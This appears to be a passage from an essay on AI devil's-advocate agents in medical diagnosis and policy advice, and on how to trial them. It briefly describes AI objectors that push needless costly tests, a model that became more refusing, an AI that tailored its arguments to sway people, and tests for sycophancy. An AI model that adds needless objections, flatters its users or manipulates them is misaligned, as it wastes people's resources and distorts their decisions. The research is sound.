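
Several research systems keep the challenge inside the AI and show the doctor only the result. Microsoft's MAI-DxO is the best known. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it is ready to give a diagnosis. One language model plays five doctors:

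- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks tests that would distinguish between them.
- Dr. Challenger plays devil's advocate, points out contrary evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests.
- Dr. Checklist checks for consistency and valid test names.

The model in the main comparison was OpenAI's o3, which is well behind current systems.

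| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with a simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Five-doctor panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Five-doctor panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Physicians averaged 19.9% on the 56 most recent cases, but they were generalists who had agreed not to use the internet or other outside resources, so the comparison favors the AI.

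Nori and colleagues varied the budget, the kinds of question allowed and the number of panels, but they never removed Dr. Challenger alone, so they did not isolate its contribution. After reading cases where the panel and plain o3 disagreed, they credited Dr. Challenger and Dr. Hypothesis with making the panel look for contrary evidence. That is plausible, but the panel also had a running list of diagnoses and a doctor watching costs. The panel's 3.3-point gain in accuracy over plain o3 was not statistically significant, but its cost saving was.

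*Thinking Like a Clinician* (Lv, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compares a diagnostic system's results with and without built-in challenge. In the challenge stage, an "angel" defends a doubtful diagnosis, a "devil" attacks it and a judge decides whether to keep it. On 1,000 heart cases, the system identified the main diagnosis 86.7% of the time without this debate and 86.3% with it, but the debate brought the full list of diagnoses closer to the list in each patient's record. A planning stage before the debate, which chose what to investigate next, raised accuracy on the main diagnosis from 75.4% to 86.7%.

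*HeartAgent* (2026) reports a better result for a specialist reviewer. Without the reviewer, the system's top three diagnoses included the correct one 4.9% less often on average. Some of that difference may come from knowledge the reviewer adds rather than from its objections. In *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026), a system for diagnosing problems scored 79.2 on 100 cases with a step that challenged its leading explanation, and 74.0 without it.

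The wording of the role may account for some of these differences. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) lets its devil's advocate concede. The agent must challenge every proposed diagnosis, but may vote to remove one only if it has a specific counterargument from the patient's notes. This resembles a protocol in which the agent always searches for objections but needs a trigger to object, which avoids some of the harm of compulsory opposition.

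### Testing a diagnosis by changing the case

You, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning*, turned the challenge into an experiment on the case notes. AI specialists take a finding that supports a diagnosis, then delete it, reverse it or replace it. They compare the model's probability for the diagnosis before and after the change:

$$\Delta P = P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{edited}}$$

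For example, if an agent deletes the mention of fluid in the lungs from a patient's notes and the estimated probability of lung injury falls from 80% to 40%, $\Delta P$ is 40 points and the diagnosis depends heavily on that finding. If the probability barely changes, the diagnosis depends little on the finding, even if the explanation emphasized it. The specialists discuss these results over several rounds, and a judge settles any remaining disagreement. The method measures what the model relies on, which may differ from what matters medically.

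The system had the highest average accuracy with all seven language models tested. With a small Llama model, it beat an ordinary step-by-step prompt by 13.2 points. Removing the edits cut accuracy from 43.3% to 23.3%, the largest drop for any component, but that test used only 30 cases, so the difference is about six diagnoses.

Two physicians, both among the paper's authors, also compared the system's reasoning with the ordinary prompt's on 12 cases. They trusted the new system more in 66.7% of their judgements and the ordinary prompt more in 16.7%. They found factual errors even in the preferred reasoning in 37.5% of their assessments. They also noted one instance of excessive investigation with the new system and none with the ordinary prompt.

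Clinicians may find such discussions hard to use. All eight clinicians interviewed for *Within the MDT Room* (2026) had trouble keeping track of each AI agent's conclusions and the evidence behind them. They still wanted to see where the agents disagreed, because this showed which parts of a diagnosis were uncertain. A short list of unresolved disagreements might therefore serve them better than a full transcript or a single answer.

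### What one objection costs

One of Nori and colleagues' cases shows how a challenge can save money. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, o3 settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered tests including a brain scan and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. On the panel, Dr. Hypothesis, rather than Dr. Challenger, raised the possibility of a poison that a patient could find in a hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitiser, and the patient admitted drinking it. A blood test confirmed this, and the total cost was $795.

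Suppose a doctor has already reached the right diagnosis for $795, and an always-on advisor has to object. It might well argue that nobody has ruled out antibiotic toxicity. If the doctor responds by ordering the tests that plain o3 ordered, the objection could add roughly $2,600. The patient also has to wait for the scan, and staff may delay treatment until the results arrive. The scan might show a harmless abnormality that leads to more appointments and perhaps an unnecessary operation. Doctors call this overdiagnosis, the discovery of a real condition that would never have caused trouble.

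The costs grow quickly if the advisor does this routinely. Imagine 1,000 similar patients, of whom 10 really have the condition that the advisor raises. A set of tests costs $2,600, detects 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other patients:

| Result of testing all 1,000 patients | |
|---|---|
| Real cases found | 9 |
| False alarms | About 50 |
| Cost of the tests | $2.6 million |
| Cost per real case found | About $290,000 |

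This could still be worthwhile for a fatal condition with a good treatment, but not for a mild one. If asking the patient or checking the drug chart could settle the same objection, raising it would add almost no work. A medical objector should therefore name the easiest check that would answer its objection, which is roughly what Dr. Stewardship requires of the panel.

Without a budget limit, MAI-DxO's panel made two more correct diagnoses per 100 patients than it did with a limit. The extra testing cost about $234,000, or $117,000 per additional correct diagnosis. Nori and colleagues included no healthy people in the benchmark, so they could not measure how often the system would send someone for tests they didn't need.

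## How to test a dissent protocol

To choose between the defaults, researchers would need to assign people to them at random, record each person's decision before the advice, and know which decisions were right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) comes closest to this design. In its experiments, laypeople answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses, choosing an answer both before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw one or two reasons why it might be wrong, and a third saw those reasons only when they had just rated their trust in the AI above 8 out of 10.

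When trust was high, the triggered objections reduced acceptance of wrong recommendations by 10–23% and raised accuracy by 8–20%. Constant objections helped less, and when the AI was overconfident, they left high-trust users worse off than no objections did. These results are encouraging for triggered dissent, but each group had only 20 to 30 people, and the objections were to the AI's recommendation rather than the user's own plan. The comparison may also be slightly unfair, because constant objections could have changed how much people trusted the AI and therefore who counted as a high-trust user.

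### Six arms

A larger trial could ask public health officials to accept or reject each of several plans. For each plan, officials read a file, privately record their choice and the probability that it is right, read the material for their arm of the trial, and answer again. The researchers prepare in advance one recommendation per plan, a case against accepting it, and a case against rejecting it. In the dissent arms, officials see the case against their first choice.

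| Arm | What officials get between the two judgements | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Time to reread the file | | |
| Recommendation | One AI recommendation | No AI | The effect of advice |
| Neutral information | The same recommendation, plus background that favours neither option | Recommendation | The effect of having more to read |
| Always-on | The same recommendation, plus objections as long as the background | Neutral information | The effect of opposition |
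| Triggered | The same recommendation, plus objections if a preset condition holds | Always-on | The effect of holding some objections back |
| On-request | The same recommendation, plus a button that shows the objections | Triggered | The effect of letting the user decide when to see them |

Without the neutral arm, nobody could tell whether officials responded to the objections or just to a longer answer. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises experiments with 301 people by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, who wrote *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Extra text could therefore hide a benefit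 of dissent by making the recommendation more convincing, or create a false benefit by making people spend longer on the file.

The neutral arm must also match the dissent arm in format. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with an AI were far more persuasive than fixed hints. If officials can argue with the objector, those in the neutral arm should be able to ask questions about the background.

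Neutral information is hard to write. A history of school closure law might favour neither side but be too dull for anyone to read, while infection figures would be interesting but might change the decision. Before the trial, people who don't know its purpose could read each text and say which option, if any, it favours.

The triggered arm has a different problem, which is that officials see objections to only some of the plans. If the trigger flags 32 of every 100 plans, as the selective advisor imagined earlier would, an overall gain of 5 percentage points would require a gain of almost 16 points on the flagged plans. Researchers should therefore run the trigger silently in every arm and also compare the flagged plans separately. This comparison is fair only if the trigger uses information from before the advice, not how much people have come to trust the AI.

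The main analysis of the on-request arm has to include officials who never press the button. Those who do press it probably already have doubts, so their results alone would be weak evidence about the default. Internal dissent would need an extra arm because it changes the recommendation itself.

### Computing the outcomes

Researchers get the rescue and harm rates by comparing each official's judgements before and after the advice. Without the first judgement, they have to infer these changes by comparing groups, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) did for some of the studies it reanalysed. Asking for a first judgement may make people more stubborn, so a random quarter of officials could skip that step. If their final accuracy matches everyone else's, the step probably did little harm.

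People also change their minds when nobody objects. In this invented example, the neutral arm shows how often:

| | Neutral information | Always-on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue rate | 12% | 30% | 18 points |
| Harm rate | 6% | 10% | 4 points |

With the always-on figures alone, the formula $r/(r+h)$ gives a break-even accuracy of 75%. But opposition itself accounts for only the differences, which give 18/(18 + 4), or about 82%. A ministry that is right 80% of the time would wrongly reject the objector if it used the 75% figure.

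A single combined score can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), more detailed advice raised the score for appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 66.9%, but people got no better at telling the AI's good advice from its bad advice. The AI was right on 75% of trials, so they could raise their score just by following it more often. Objections also get unearned credit when most first judgements are wrong, so the trial should report both rates and use a mix of sound and flawed plans close to what officials see at work.

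Calibration needs a separate measure. Suppose an official makes four decisions, is 90% sure of each, and is right about three. The official's Brier score, where lower is better, is

$$\frac{3 \times (0.9-1)^2 + (0.9-0)^2}{4} = 0.21$$

The official then reads objections and keeps all four decisions, but might become less confident in either of two ways:

| | Confidence in the three right decisions | Confidence in the wrong one | Average confidence | Brier score |
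|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the objections | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.21 |
| Less sure of everything | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.19 |
| Less sure of the wrong decision | 90% | 60% | 82.5% | 0.10 |

In the middle row, average confidence equals the 75% success rate, but the official can't tell which decision is wrong. The last row is much more useful, even though its average confidence is too high. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, proposes calibration as the main benchmark for judgement, but this trial should report the Brier score and how much more confident officials are in right decisions than in wrong ones.

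A test should count the time spent on any work that an objection creates. If an official reads an objection in two minutes and then asks three hospitals for their rosters, the time spent getting the rosters counts too.

### Whether people keep reading

A one-day trial would miss the risk that officials stop reading the objections after a few months, and even a long trial could measure this badly. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. From their first tenth of reviews to their last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

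That looks like declining attention, but Yu and colleagues couldn't rule out that the code had improved. Elapsed time suggested the opposite, since the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 in the later half, probably because requests sat in a queue. The wording of comments may not reveal declining attention either. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found a change in reviewers' behaviour but not the predicted decline in their language.

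A more direct test is to occasionally include an objection that is decisive and easy to check. For example, the objector might point out that two of the four weeks of closure fall in the school holidays. Researchers could compare how many officials act on such objections in the first week and in the twelfth.

Even then, a decline wouldn't prove that people had tired of objections. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that experts became less willing to accept an AI's advice as the study went on, including those the AI had rarely contradicted. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a test of warnings about chatbot risks, everyone started with a period without warnings, so the before-and-after differences could reflect other changes over time.

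Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a design that separates these effects. Some people have the system throughout and some never have it. Others start at staggered times, and the rest start with it and lose it at staggered times. In week 12 of a dissent trial, the results might look like this:

| Experience of objections | Right decisions in week 12 |
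|---|---|
| Never had them | 70% |
| Getting them for the first time | 75% |
| Had them every week | 71% |
| Had them until week 11, but not now | 72% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 5 points, which habituation reduces to 1. Researchers who ran only the first and third groups would find almost no effect and might conclude that the objections were useless, when the real problem was overuse. The last group is 2 points above the first, which would suggest that officials had learned to raise objections themselves.

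Many trials randomise each decision separately, so the same person sometimes gets help and sometimes doesn't. This saves money, but an official who read the objector's point about nurses' childcare on Monday may think of it unprompted on Tuesday, which makes the objector look less useful than it is. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with repeated exposure.

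The trial also shouldn't reveal the right answers as it goes along, because a minister rarely finds out whether rejecting an objection was a mistake. In a study by Jones and colleagues, people who were told the right answer after each question later followed a reliably accurate AI 67% of the time and a reliably wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned which one to trust.

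### Why trust ratings can't replace decisions

Trust and satisfaction ratings can miss large changes in what people decide. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 people rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and rank them again. For half of the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their job, income, values and other circumstances. This raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, but made no detectable difference to seven ratings of the AI, including its trustworthiness, correctness and quality.

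Participants reported feeling more influenced, so they were at least partly aware of the effect. The stocks had no correct order, so the experiment can't show whether the changes were mistakes. But if the AI had been pushing a bad investment, a developer looking only at ratings wouldn't have noticed. Ratings can also run opposite to accuracy. In one case, the most accurate groups arguing with an AI devil's advocate rated their own performance lowest. Ratings are still worth collecting, because people may switch off an objector they hate, but they shouldn't determine whether a dissent protocol passes or fails.

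### How many decisions the trial needs

Suppose officials are right 70% of the time with neutral information, and the trial should be able to detect a rise to 75%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance (the power) of finding a real one. For two proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent decisions per arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.3975}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

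With six arms, that makes 7,500 decisions. If the researchers want to draw conclusions from all five comparisons in the table of arms, they should probably tighten the significance threshold from 5% to 1% for each, which raises the number of decisions to about 1,860 per arm.

Decisions by one official are not independent, because a careful official tends to be right more often than a careless one. Nor are decisions from officials who work together. If $m$ is the number of decisions in each cluster and $\rho$ is how strongly they correlate, researchers multiply the sample by

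$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

We used the same expression to calculate how little ten copies of an AI forecaster add to one. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives an example with $m = 20$ and $\rho = 0.05$, where the result is 1.95. If each official makes 20 decisions, an arm therefore needs about 2,440 decisions from 122 officials, and the six arms need 732 officials.

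Even if each official made 100 decisions, an arm would still need about 75 officials. The correlation is a guess until someone runs a pilot. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20, and at 0.20 an arm would need 300 officials making 20 decisions each. If five officials discuss a plan and decide together, their decision counts once.

Of 1,250 independent decisions, about 875 start out right and 375 wrong. A harm rate of 10% would then have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way, and a rescue rate of 30% would have a margin of almost 5. The trial also needs a large pool of plans. If every official judged the same 20, the results might depend on something peculiar to those plans, and recruiting more officials wouldn't fix that.

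### Decisions without an answer key

Questions such as whether a country should close its schools have no answer that researchers can look up. Researchers have four ways to test a dissent protocol without one, and each has a serious weakness.

Testers can ask officials for forecasts that later events will settle, such as the probability that hospital admissions exceed 5,000 by the end of the month. The Behavioural Insights Team recommends recording such forecasts before a decision, so that nobody can misremember them. But if the schools close, we will never see how many admissions there would have been with the schools open. Forecasts also leave out value judgements, such as how many lost school days an avoided death is worth. And if all the officials forecast the same outbreak, one surprising month could make almost all of them wrong at once.

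Seeded errors give quicker results. Researchers take a sound plan and, without telling the objector, plant a fault in it, such as a figure for nurses with children that is ten times too low. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), an assistant answered helpfully for two rounds and then gave plausible but wrong answers in the third. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) fixed its AI's accuracy at 80% but kept the first five suggestions correct so that people wouldn't lose confidence. Such designs are tidy but artificial, because real errors can occur before people trust the system. Researchers also tend to plant faults that have a clear answer, whereas the worst policy mistakes often come from an assumption that everyone shares, including the researchers.

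Experts can rate the decisions without knowing which arm produced them. They can judge trade-offs that a forecast leaves out, but they may prefer a thorough document to a good decision. An official who has just read six objections will probably mention some of them, which could reveal the arm. Showing experts only the decision and a short summary in a standard format would reduce both problems.

Finally, researchers can use past cases that were not in the model's training data, such as outbreaks after its training ended or cases from unpublished files, with web access switched off. Otherwise, the objector's advice might look good because it had access to the outcome. Removing country names is not enough, since a model may identify an outbreak from its dates and case counts. Outcomes also depend partly on luck, so a reckless plan that happened to work would count as right.

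Seeded errors are probably the best way to measure rescue and harm rates, because researchers can give officials sound and faulty versions of the same plan. Forecasts are better for measuring calibration. If a protocol did well on both tests and experts also preferred its decisions, the three methods' different weaknesses would be unlikely to explain all three results.

### Changing models and changing users

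Human uplift studies, which measure how much access to AI improves people's performance, have already run into many of these problems. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 experts who had run such studies. The studies the experts discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000, so a dissent trial with 732 officials would be unusually large.

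A developer can change an AI model during a trial without announcing it. One expert working on a cybersecurity study noticed the same model starting to refuse more requests. If an update made the objector gentler halfway through a 12-week dissent trial, researchers could mistake the change for habituation. Researchers can ask the developer for a frozen version, but by the time they publish, officials may be using a much better model. Researchers can also assign two models at random, as Conlon and Schwardmann did with GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o. A result that holds for both a weak and a strong model is more likely to hold for the next model.

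Users also change as they gain experience with AI. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that complete novices might gain little from AI, but the same people could do well after six months of learning to use it. In a dissent trial, experienced users may have learned to discount an objector's exaggerations, while novices may either believe everything it says or ignore it. Researchers can measure experience beforehand and balance it across the arms, but they can't recruit the officials who will be using these systems in 2028. A trial therefore shows how one version of an objector affected people with a certain amount of practice, and researchers would have to repeat at least part of it every year or two.

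The no-AI arm may be the hardest to maintain, because officials can consult a chatbot on their own phones. The experts suggested lending participants restricted laptops and letting them admit to cheating at the end without losing their pay. Officials will also know whether they are talking to an AI, and their expectations could affect the results. Researchers can at least avoid telling them which arm is expected to do best.

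### Testing the objector first

The trial could find no benefit because dissent doesn't help or because this objector was bad at dissenting. Researchers can mostly rule out the second explanation before the trial by testing the objector on a few hundred pairs of plans, which costs much less than the trial. The two plans in each pair are identical except that one has a serious fault.

Reviewers first check accuracy by splitting each objection into separate factual claims and looking them up in the file or an outside source. An objection may correctly say that many nurses have young children but invent the claim that a third of them will miss work. One false figure can discredit several good points, so the trial should report both the share of objections with any false claim and the share of all claims that are false.

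The strength of an objection needs a different test, because a true objection can be trivial. Experts who don't know which plans are faulty could judge whether each objection, if true, should change the decision. A good objector should produce many more strong objections to the faulty plans than to the sound ones. Ordinary officials should also rate the objections, because a weak objection that convinces them is likely to do harm.

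The pairs also show how often a triggered objector objects to sound plans. If it objects to 160 of 200 faulty plans and 40 of the 200 sound ones, its rates are 80% and 20%, the same as those of the selective advisor imagined earlier, each with a margin of error of about 5 or 6 percentage points. An always-on objector objects to every plan, so only the strength of its objections can distinguish faulty plans from sound ones.

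Two further tests check for sycophancy. Researchers can give the objector the same plan twice, once from a user who loves it and once from a user who doubts it, and see whether the objections are weaker for the user who loves it. They can also respond to a sound objection with either annoyance or evidence that refutes it. The objector should withdraw the objection only in response to the evidence.

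AI judges could do much of this checking. Rahman, Cowan and Desai used one to confirm that their AI had drawn on the same evidence in every group. They didn't tell the judge which group each transcript came from, and they repeated the check with a second model. But AI judges may miss the same things the objector misses, so people should recheck a sample. Once the pairs of plans exist, a developer can rerun the automated checks whenever the model changes, which is much easier than recruiting another 732 officials.
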